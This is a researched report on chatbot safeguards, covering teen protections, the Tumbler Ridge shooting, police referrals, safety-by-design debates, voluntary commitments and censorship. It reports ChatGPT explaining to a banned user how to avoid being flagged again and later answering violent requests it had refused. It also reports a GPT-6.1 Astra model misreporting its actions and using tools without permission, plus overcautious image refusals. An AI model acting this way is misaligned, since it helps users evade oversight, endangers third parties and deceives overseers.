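OpenAI added the principles behind these limits to its Model Spec in December 2025. *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT* (Curry, 2025) described this as a response to growing pressure over teenagers' use of chatbots. The most important principle puts a teenager's safety ahead of other goals, such as the freedom to explore a subject, when they conflict. An adult and a fifteen-year-old can therefore get different answers to the same question.

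California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. New York has had a similar but narrower law since November 2025. Neither law sets a minimum success rate for recognising a user in danger, so an operator could comply even if its procedure often fails.

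### The retraining of October 2025

OpenAI's largest reported improvement came from retraining GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and family doctors wrote ideal answers, rated answers from different models or advised on what a good response looks like. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses, which it used to train the model and measure the result.

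OpenAI announced that, by its own estimate, responses falling short of these guides had become 65% to 80% less common. The estimate used recent real conversations to compare the new model with the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August. Clinicians separately compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, using more than 1,800 answers to difficult conversations. An automatic grader also scored the new and previous versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 test conversations for each subject.

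| Subject | Fall in poor responses in real use (OpenAI's estimate) | Fall in poor responses according to clinicians | Acceptable answers on the automatic test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | about 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

The clinicians' figures are the best evidence of the three, since they don't depend on a grader that OpenAI built. But some of the clinicians may have judged a model trained on answers that they or their colleagues wrote. They also disagreed fairly often. Two clinicians gave the same verdict on an answer 71% to 77% of the time, whereas two people choosing at random between "desirable" and "undesirable" would agree about half the time.

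These falls are relative, so they don't show how many poor answers remain. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce poor answers, so the rate in ordinary use should be much lower. The company did not publish that rate.

The estimate from real use depends on finding the relevant conversations. OpenAI estimated that around 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of planning or intending suicide. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, so that share would be about 1.35 million people. The company cautions that small changes in how it measures something so rare can alter the figures a lot. A system that mostly detects explicit statements would also provide little evidence of how the model treats people who only hint at suicidal thoughts.

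*What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that a lab at M.I.T. also found that the new model did significantly better in simulated mental health crises. Earlier that year, the lab and OpenAI had studied heavy users together, and the company's safety researchers had then suggested prompting people to take breaks during very long sessions. Some employees thought the study was too small to act on. OpenAI adopted the idea only months later, after reports of how badly some users had been affected.

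Lawsuits can't yet show whether the retraining worked. When a family sued over another suicide, OpenAI pointed to its October update, but The Decoder notes that the earlier cases involving minors happened before the update.

### An outside test of ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026 and promised stronger built-in protection, notices to parents about dangerous chats and less friend-like behaviour. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families, tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. In October, its research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, published the results in *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which rates the product an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18.

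The chatbot refused explicit sexual role play. But when testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, no parent received an alert. If alerts went out in 22% of such cases, twelve in a row without one would happen only about 5% of the time, so the true rate for conversations like these is probably lower. Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026) reports that the product failed on three of the five severe harms that Common Sense treats as red lines, and that it kept inviting users to continue talking even in a crisis.

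OpenAI replied that the tests did not reflect how its safeguards for teenagers work. It may be right about the alerts, because they are meant for rare cases of acute distress and new accounts give the system and its reviewers little history to judge. But a teenager in crisis may also have a new account, and a parent who has switched on alerts will probably assume that explicit talk of suicide triggers one.

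Common Sense and OpenAI also disagree about access. Common Sense wants teenagers to stay off ChatGPT until OpenAI can offer a safe version. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) compares such a delay to telling an earlier generation to avoid the internet until they turned 18. OpenAI says that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week. That figure shows how useful the product is to most teenagers, but a serious failure affecting a small minority could still outweigh the benefit. Neither side has published data that would settle the question.

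### The account OpenAI banned before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then died by suicide. Two victims were relatives killed at home. The other six, five of them pupils aged 12 and 13, died at the shooter's former school.

OpenAI had banned the shooter from ChatGPT in June 2025. Its automated system flagged messages about gun violence, and about a dozen employees reviewed them, according to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026). The company decided not to tell the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, confirmed the main facts in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. She wrote that OpenAI had not identified "credible and imminent planning", which its rules then required for a police referral.

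After the police named the shooter, OpenAI discovered the shooter's second ChatGPT account and reported it to the police. The company's system for catching banned users who came back had failed to catch the shooter's return.

Information about the shooter's second account comes mainly from Mark Follman, a reporter for the magazine *Mother Jones*, who reviewed large parts of the chat history. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) summarised his findings in September. ChatGPT reportedly explained to the shooter why OpenAI had flagged the first account and how to avoid another flag. It refused some violent requests but later answered versions of them. The final exchanges, on the day of the attack, were reportedly about the timing of earlier school shootings. OpenAI declined to answer Follman's questions, including whether its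 systems had ever flagged the second account.

If the report is accurate, the ban did little more than make the user more careful, and the model's training failed repeatedly, a separate problem from the decision about the police.

### Who knew what, and what the province alleges

British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 21 September. The province alleges that OpenAI could have prevented the shooting by warning the police. Bot Mutiny's *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) reports that the province also alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled safety team members who recommended doing so. The lawsuit bases this claim on whistleblowers who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*. O'Leary's letter confirms that people reviewed the account and decided against a referral, but not that anyone overruled safety team members. The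 province wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

Survivors and families have also sued OpenAI. Thirty new plaintiffs joined them around the start of September, bringing the number of claims to 37 (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new lawsuits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province's attorney general says the company has also refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026).

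Even if the court accepts the province's account of the decision, it will have to consider what the police would have done if warned. Nearly eight months passed between the ban and the attack. A police visit in June 2025 might have led to help or the removal of weapons, or it might have changed nothing.

### A lower threshold for calling the police

OpenAI still refers a case when it sees an imminent and credible risk that someone will harm others, and the wording of this threshold is almost unchanged. Under the newer criteria, however, a user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to find such a risk. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O’Leary wrote that under these criteria OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025.

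According to her letter, OpenAI had loosened the criteria "several months" earlier, and so before the shooting. If the company had checked its recent bans against the new criteria, it might have found the account in time. She did not mention any such check in the letter, but she promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds for automated flags. In a public statement in April 2026, OpenAI explained the looser criteria to users and announced that adults could choose a contact for it to notify if they seemed to need support.

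Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, raised the possibility of a law requiring companies to report threats to the police, and said he didn't expect it to stifle innovation, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. Van Dort also argues for a legal framework, since American companies must report child sexual abuse material they discover but have no comparable general duty to report threats of violence.

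Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, disagreed in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, calling for AI companies to be more open about their practices instead of sending more users to the police. One reason for caution about mandatory reporting is that legal penalties would encourage companies to report whenever they were in doubt. People use chatbots to write crime fiction, vent about a boss or describe violent thoughts that frighten them, and some would stop if they expected a police visit. But openness alone would not have alerted anyone to this user. A government could combine the two proposals by requiring companies to report a narrow class of threats and to publish how often they report and how often they are wrong.

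### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no figure for earlier quarters. OpenAI also didn't say which countries were involved or how many referrals led to charges. It has at least 900 million weekly users, so 200 referrals is about one for every 4.5 million users. The company is evidently not reporting everyone who writes something alarming, but the figure doesn't show how many real threats it missed or how many harmless people it reported.

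OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news reports. One concerned a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to the Brazilian authorities. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August, with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. He was therefore arrested on about 20 June, so the referral can't be one of the 200 OpenAI counted from July onwards.

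His lawyer says he is not guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. Without those replies, police couldn't tell whether the chatbot had steered the conversation towards violence or he had persisted after it tried to calm him.

Human review also limits how quickly OpenAI can act. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that reads such messages and cannot keep up. If that is still true, lowering the threshold for automated flags could lengthen the queue and delay the most urgent cases.

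### The limits of October 2026

In the same announcement, OpenAI said that new limits on what ChatGPT will discuss would take effect over the following weeks. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will no longer give teenagers practical information about weapons or security systems, even when nothing in their chats suggests violence. Adults will face similar caution only if their recent chats contain warning signs.

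Other limits apply to everyone. ChatGPT will answer questions about earlier mass attacks and their perpetrators in less detail. It won't reconstruct an attack, describe how the attacker got the weapons, or compare in detail how much harm different attacks caused. Users can still ask about the effects on victims and communities, or how to recognise warning signs.

OpenAI applies these limits whatever the user's age or reason for asking, even when the information is available elsewhere online. A historian or journalist therefore gets the same reduced answer as a potential imitator. All of them can still look the facts up, so they mostly lose convenience. The case for the limit therefore depends on what a chatbot adds to a search engine, such as combining scattered details into a comparison and answering follow-up questions at any hour. The *Mother Jones* account, published five weeks before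 the announcement, suggests that the Tumbler Ridge shooter used ChatGPT in roughly this way.

ChatGPT will also be able to end a conversation when someone seems fixated on violence or on seriously hurting another person. If this happens several times, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account, as Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports. The company says it is working with mental health and violence-prevention experts on ways to intervene earlier, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026).

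Ending the chat stops the model from reinforcing a user's fixation. If Follman's account is right, repeated refusals failed to do that in Tumbler Ridge. But ending the chat also cuts off someone who may be confiding violent thoughts for the first time, and OpenAI's approach to self-harm depends on keeping people talking long enough to direct them to help. A user can also switch to another chatbot or open a new account, as the shooter did.

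### Users in the wrong age group

The stricter rules for teenagers make mistakes in age prediction more serious. A fifteen-year-old mistaken for an adult gets the adult version, while an adult mistaken for a teenager loses practical information about weapons and security systems that a hunter or a locksmith may need. If ChatGPT had 800 million adult users and the system misjudged 1% of them, eight million adults would get the version for teenagers.

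Adults whom OpenAI mistakes for teenagers can regain access to the adult version by confirming their age through Persona, an outside verification company, but they have to give it personal information. OpenAI can misclassify fewer adults by requiring stronger evidence before it treats someone as a teenager, but more teenagers would then get the adult version.

Since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it closes a teenager's account over violent threats or acts. It is working on a similar alert for paused accounts. Moonshot, a violence-prevention organisation that advised OpenAI on the alerts, supports them because parents can often step in early. A false alarm would still be serious for a teenager who had been writing a horror story, though less serious than a visit from the police.

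OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first should appear in early 2027 and cover the second half of 2026, with anonymised examples and data on how well the safeguards work. Rijo notes that the company has not committed to publishing referrals by country, the number of chats it ends or the error rate of its age prediction.

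## Whether changing safeguards after incidents is enough

Many of the changes described so far came after users, journalists or researchers found a problem. OpenAI defends a version of this practice as iterative deployment, in which it releases models in steps and uses what it learns from real use to improve the safeguards. Critics favour safety by design, in which a company works out the likely abuses and builds safeguards against them before launch.

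### The case for learning from real use

In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI described its experience after nearly two years of giving outside developers access to GPT-3. It had prepared mainly for political disinformation and malware, but it caught hundreds of people and groups misusing the model for a much wider range of purposes, such as advertising dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies.

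One of OpenAI's early precautions was to limit the length of generated texts, because past propagandists had written long, misleading articles by hand. A pilot study found that the limits had little effect on rule-breaking, and the company later suspected that short posts were the greater risk. Public test sets didn't help much either, because they often left out kinds of output that OpenAI had found were associated with misuse, such as erotic text.

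OpenAI argues more broadly in *How we think about safety and alignment* that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The company at first withheld GPT-2, an early model, for fear of malicious use. At the time it expected very powerful AI to arrive in one sudden leap, so it treated existing systems with more caution than their abilities seemed to require. It now expects a series of gradually stronger systems, and believes developers can learn from each one how to make the next one safe.

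Caution also has drawbacks that are easy to overlook. Jang (2025), in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, argues that a company notices the harm a tool does but never sees what people would have made with fewer restrictions. Jang led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, whose image tool had refused requests such as making a person in a picture look heavier. These refusals implied that being heavy was somehow offensive.

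This reasoning works best when early failures are small and the company can still change the product. It is much weaker for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, or for one whose weights are already public. OpenAI accepts part of this. It says in the same document that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, and that some future models may be suitable only for trusted users.

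The disagreement is therefore largely about who bears the burden of proof. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, was the first author of the 2022 article but criticised the later document. According to Fortune (2025), he argued that it makes the company inclined to release a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

### The case for building safeguards first

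Thorn (2024) defines safety by design as anticipating threats during development instead of adding solutions after harm has occurred. The strongest evidence for this approach is that people foresaw several of the worst harms. In April 2024, 20 months before the Grok scandal, Thorn warned that offenders were turning ordinary pictures of children into sexual ones and had built services to "nudify" them. xAI could therefore have learned about this misuse before a public launch.

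OpenAI had also built classifiers for text about self-harm by 2022, yet in early 2025 its investigators were still not searching ChatGPT for signs that users were in distress. Marchal and Xu point out that many other abuses, such as impersonation, scams and fake personas, existed before generative AI, which mainly made them cheaper and easier.

Developers can predict a type of harm more easily than they can predict how a product will cause it. xAI could have predicted that a chatbot might write antisemitic posts, but its staff had to test several versions of Grok's instructions to find the three lines responsible. Testing before launch can find some of these faults, but probably not all.

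A second argument is that the people harmed while a company learns from its mistakes may not be its users. A user who tries a new chatbot accepts some risk of bad answers, but the women and girls in Grok's pictures had not agreed to take part. In its 2022 article, OpenAI acknowledges that a product can benefit its users while harming other people. A company that learns mainly from its users' satisfaction may be slow to notice such harm.

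Learning from incidents also favours whoever can attract attention. For example, OpenAI responded more fully to Mindgard's report of violent images only after the BBC contacted the company. A private person with the same complaint would probably have waited longer.

### The child-safety promises of April 2024

Ten companies agreed in April 2024 to follow principles that Thorn and All Tech Is Human had drawn up to prevent AI-generated child sexual abuse material. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Invoke, an image-generation company, joined in July, but xAI was not among the eleven.

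The companies promised to keep abuse material out of their training data, to test whether their models could produce it, and to block and report attempts to make it. They also promised to publish their progress, so this is one of the few cases where outsiders can compare a safety promise with what the companies did later.

Portnoff (2024), in *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report*, found that two of the smaller companies had no new progress to report in October 2024: Civitai, which hosts other people's models, and Metaphysic, which makes video for film studios. Civitai said that other work had taken priority, and Metaphysic was busy raising money. Thorn (2025) reported that by January 2025 Civitai had begun checking generated images and had removed 183 models that people had optimised for making abuse images.

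The first annual *Safety by Design* report (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) covers all the companies up to April 2025. Its chapters on training data, testing, labelling the origin of pictures and blocking abuse list remaining work for only four companies. The table gives examples.

| Company | What it reported | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Civitai | Detected about 338,000 prompts for sexual content involving children | Labels of a picture's origin that are hard to strip out |
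| Invoke, hosted service | Detected and reported 3,302 such prompts | Checks for abuse in uploaded and finished pictures |
| Metaphysic | Reviewed all its training data | Regular tests of whether its models can make abuse material |
| Mistral AI | Filtered nudity from all its training data | Checks on what its hosted models produce |

Several larger companies reported substantial work. Google wrote more than 19,000 test prompts and evaluated over 700,000 answers in 2024. It also found and reported abuse material while preparing training data. Anthropic had tested all its new models for child-safety risks, but a year after signing it was still setting up checks of its training images against lists of known abuse material.

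Thorn did not check any of this, and companies could choose whether to let it list their gaps. The counts also include only what the companies caught. Civitai found 191 abuse images among its models' output, using detectors that it said were 75% to 80% accurate, so the detectors probably missed some.

The promises seem to have produced real but uneven work. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a review of the first year, reports that companies had blocked hundreds of thousands of attempts to generate harmful content. It also found that ordinary nudity filters can miss abuse material, that too few companies had dealt with models combining innocent pictures of children with adult sexual content, and that almost no open-source releases labelled their pictures' origin. Thorn has since moved to yearly reports for companies "who choose to participate", so a company that falls behind can decline to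 take part.

### How other promises fared

Studies of other voluntary promises have found similar results. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on their 2023 and 2024 promises to the American government. They turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

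The average score was 53%, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero means only that the researchers did not find sufficient public evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. But the White House had not created a way to monitor the promises, so outsiders could not tell whether a company was keeping its measures secret or had taken none.

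Recommendations from outsiders may have even less effect. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, urged developers to improve the safeguards on products that other companies build with their models. Six months later, the Center's *AI Developers Fail To Shore Up Third-Party Safeguards, CAP Report Says* reported that none of the six developers it reviewed had made the recommended changes to their public policies.

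Some developers have also weakened their promises. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, gave no company a safety grade above C+. The institute's evaluators accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts", according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades. The grades reflect the institute's own priorities, which go well beyond harmful output.

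### What the incident databases show

Aviation became much safer over decades, partly because investigators publish detailed accounts of accidents that the whole industry can learn from. The AI Incident Database was created to do the same for AI, but its entries come mostly from news reports, which rarely explain what went wrong inside a system.

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed all 962 incidents in the database and 4,743 related reports. Only 48 incidents (5%) had a recorded official response from a company or person allegedly responsible. Editors began tagging responses only in 2023, but the share was still 5.8% among incidents added since then.

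Companies that were easy to identify were no more likely to answer for an incident. Many incidents involving systems that a large technology company had both built and run drew few or no formal responses, while deepfakes with no known maker created the greatest demand for new laws. There was tentative evidence that organisations received more substantial responses than individual users did. An organisation might get a formal investigation, for example, where a user might get a blog post. This supports the complaint that attention and influence affect what gets fixed.

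*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study of press-reported responses to AI incidents. The researchers collected 9,705 entries from three databases and used a language model to sort the responses in 6,893 of them. An existing list of ways to reduce AI risk did not cover many of these responses, so they added four categories: corrections and restrictions, legal action, financial measures, and avoidance or denial. In each database, between 77% and 81% of the sorted entries contained at least one response in the new categories.

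The researchers warn that their figures don't show whether a response reduced harm or prevented similar incidents. They did not check whether companies had done what they announced, so they recorded a promised filter the same way whether it worked, failed or was never built.

### Whether fixes last

There appears to be no systematic study of how long safeguards hold after an incident. To do one, researchers would have to choose incidents by a fixed rule, record each change with its date, and then try the original prompts and new variants at regular intervals. The closest evidence comes from tests by journalists and security companies, such as the Reuters tests of Grok in January 2026. These tests cover a few famous cases over weeks or months.

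Those cases are a biased sample, because successful fixes are less newsworthy than failed ones, and outsiders never hear about most faults that a company finds and corrects itself. Suppose developers fix 100 faults and half of the fixes hold. If the press covers 60% of the failed fixes but only 10% of the successful ones, readers will hear of 30 failures and 5 successes, and may conclude that 86% of fixes fail.

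Other gaps in the record make companies look better than they are. Nobody counts the private conversations in which a chatbot gave harmful advice and the user told no one. Marchal and Xu add that people may find misuse hard to detect or report because the technology is so new.

Changes in companies' written rules would be easier to study, but there seems to be no systematic history of their rules on harmful output either. Researchers have studied similar changes in related areas. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) tracks privacy policies over time, and *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) traces 205 changes in 48 companies' rules for reporting AI weaknesses, largely using archived web pages.

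Companies don't make such research easy. *The Governance of Intimacy* (2026) examined six platforms for romantic conversation with AI and found that only Grok let readers compare earlier versions of its terms of service. Even a complete archive would show only what a company had promised, so researchers would still have to test the models.

The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) is similarly cautious. It describes real progress in training safer models and monitoring their output, but says it is often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm.

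### Rules that became looser

Developers sometimes loosen safeguards too. OpenAI relaxed several rules when it launched a new image generator in ChatGPT in March 2025. OpenAI's Joanne Jang said the company was moving from blanket refusals on sensitive subjects to a more precise approach focused on preventing real-world harm.

OpenAI began to allow pictures of public figures because it didn't want to decide who was important enough for special protection. Public figures could opt out. OpenAI also stopped treating requests as offensive merely because they might make its staff uncomfortable, and it allowed hate symbols such as swastikas in some educational or cultural contexts. It kept stricter rules for people under 18. Jang expected the policies to change again and wrote that updating them in response to feedback "isn't failure".

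OpenAI has since tightened some of its rules on images. It introduced an opt-in rule for living people in Sora 2 and added safeguards against gory and sexualised pictures in June 2026. Neither change reversed the general approach of March 2025, because Sora was a separate product and the June safeguards concerned a particular kind of prompt.

OpenAI had also signalled that it would let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT once it could verify their age and keep minors out, but this second relaxation has not happened. After several postponements, the plan had no launch date in September 2026 and the existing restrictions still applied, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). OpenAI held the feature back because the age safeguard was not ready.

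Loosening rules can be an improvement, as when a model stops refusing harmless requests. But it is also when learning from real use is riskiest, because the people depicted in images bear the consequences if the company has misjudged. An opt-out list, for example, does little for someone who doesn't know that the tool can depict them.

### Stopping a release before any harm

Developers do sometimes act before an incident occurs. In September 2026, OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in ChatGPT within days or weeks. Zeff (2026) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two areas. It wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools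 even when that might be unsafe.

The decision meant giving up the launch of a model that was better than earlier ones at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. It shows that internal tests can lead a company to stop a launch even when it has strong reasons to go ahead. In 2025, by contrast, OpenAI had released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite some expert testers' doubts.

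But Zeff calls the decision rare, and it followed a summer of reports about AI systems across the industry behaving unpredictably. Those earlier incidents may have made OpenAI more careful. The case is also weak evidence about how companies would treat a model that was merely too easy to misuse, because the faults concerned the model's own conduct rather than how readily it helped people do harm.

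A closer example is the off switch that Anthropic built into its computer-operating tool before launch, as a precaution against spammers. Such cases get little publicity because nothing goes wrong, so there are probably more of them than have been reported.

### What the law requires before release

The European Union has gone furthest among Western governments in asking for safeguards in advance. Thorn says the code of practice accompanying the EU's AI Act calls on developers to document how they remove child sexual abuse material from training data and to treat such material as a systemic risk. The EU's new ban on undressing tools also gives developers of general image generators a reason to consider this abuse before selling their products.

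These duties leave much to the companies' discretion. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, the Future of Life Institute notes that five large developers published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Some of the frameworks lacked numerical limits, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the final decision. When a framework has no numerical limits, outsiders can learn little from it about which test result would stop a launch.

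The United States relies more on responding after harm occurs. Its 48-hour deadline for removing intimate images starts only when a platform receives a valid request, and many people may have copied the images by then. OpenAI has urged Congress to pass a national law with safety requirements for the few laboratories that build the most capable systems. A law that narrow could leave out smaller companies, even though a simple undressing app can do serious damage without a leading model.

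American law can hinder testing because it prohibits developers from trying to make a model produce child sexual abuse material. Thorn wants governments and companies to set up partnerships in which such tests would be legal.

China asks for much more preparation. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) cites a report that China's internet regulator requires each provider to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are "safe", and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

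### The same tools in a censor's hands

Ball and Hackemann use the Chinese rules to argue more broadly that the methods used to stop a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre. Governments and companies choose which subjects to forbid, so every improvement in safeguards also gives censors a better tool.

There are examples of censorship at each stage of development. Chinese companies filter politically sensitive text from training data and train their models to refuse questions about it. Journalists also watched the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, presumably because a filter had caught it. The effects can also spread abroad unintentionally. Western models give censored answers when users write in simplified Chinese, because the available training text already reflects the government's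 restrictions.

One reply is that censors don't depend on this research. A government can ban a foreign chatbot, as China has done, and even a crude list of forbidden words suppresses a lot. If OpenAI stopped training ChatGPT to refuse bomb recipes, people in China would gain little and potential victims elsewhere would lose some protection. Ball and Hackemann themselves oppose halting safety research, partly because of reported suicides linked to poorly behaved chatbots.

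One libertarian argument is that adults should decide for themselves what to read, and that jailbreaks protect against censorship, much like software that gets around internet blocks. This argument has some force for political information but much less for fake nudes, where the person depicted needs protection from the person writing the prompt.

The objection is most convincing against safeguards that companies can change in secret. Ball and Hackemann rank system prompts and filters as the easiest controls to alter, which is also why developers use them first after an incident. A company can use these controls to block dangerous requests within hours, but it can also use them to hide embarrassing facts just as quickly.

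Ball and Hackemann therefore want independent auditors to see the rules and training data, and they want standard tests that can detect suppressed information without the company's cooperation. They also want users to have several competing models to choose from. Openness can help, as when xAI let users read Grok's system prompt and they discovered the instruction that shielded Musk and Trump.
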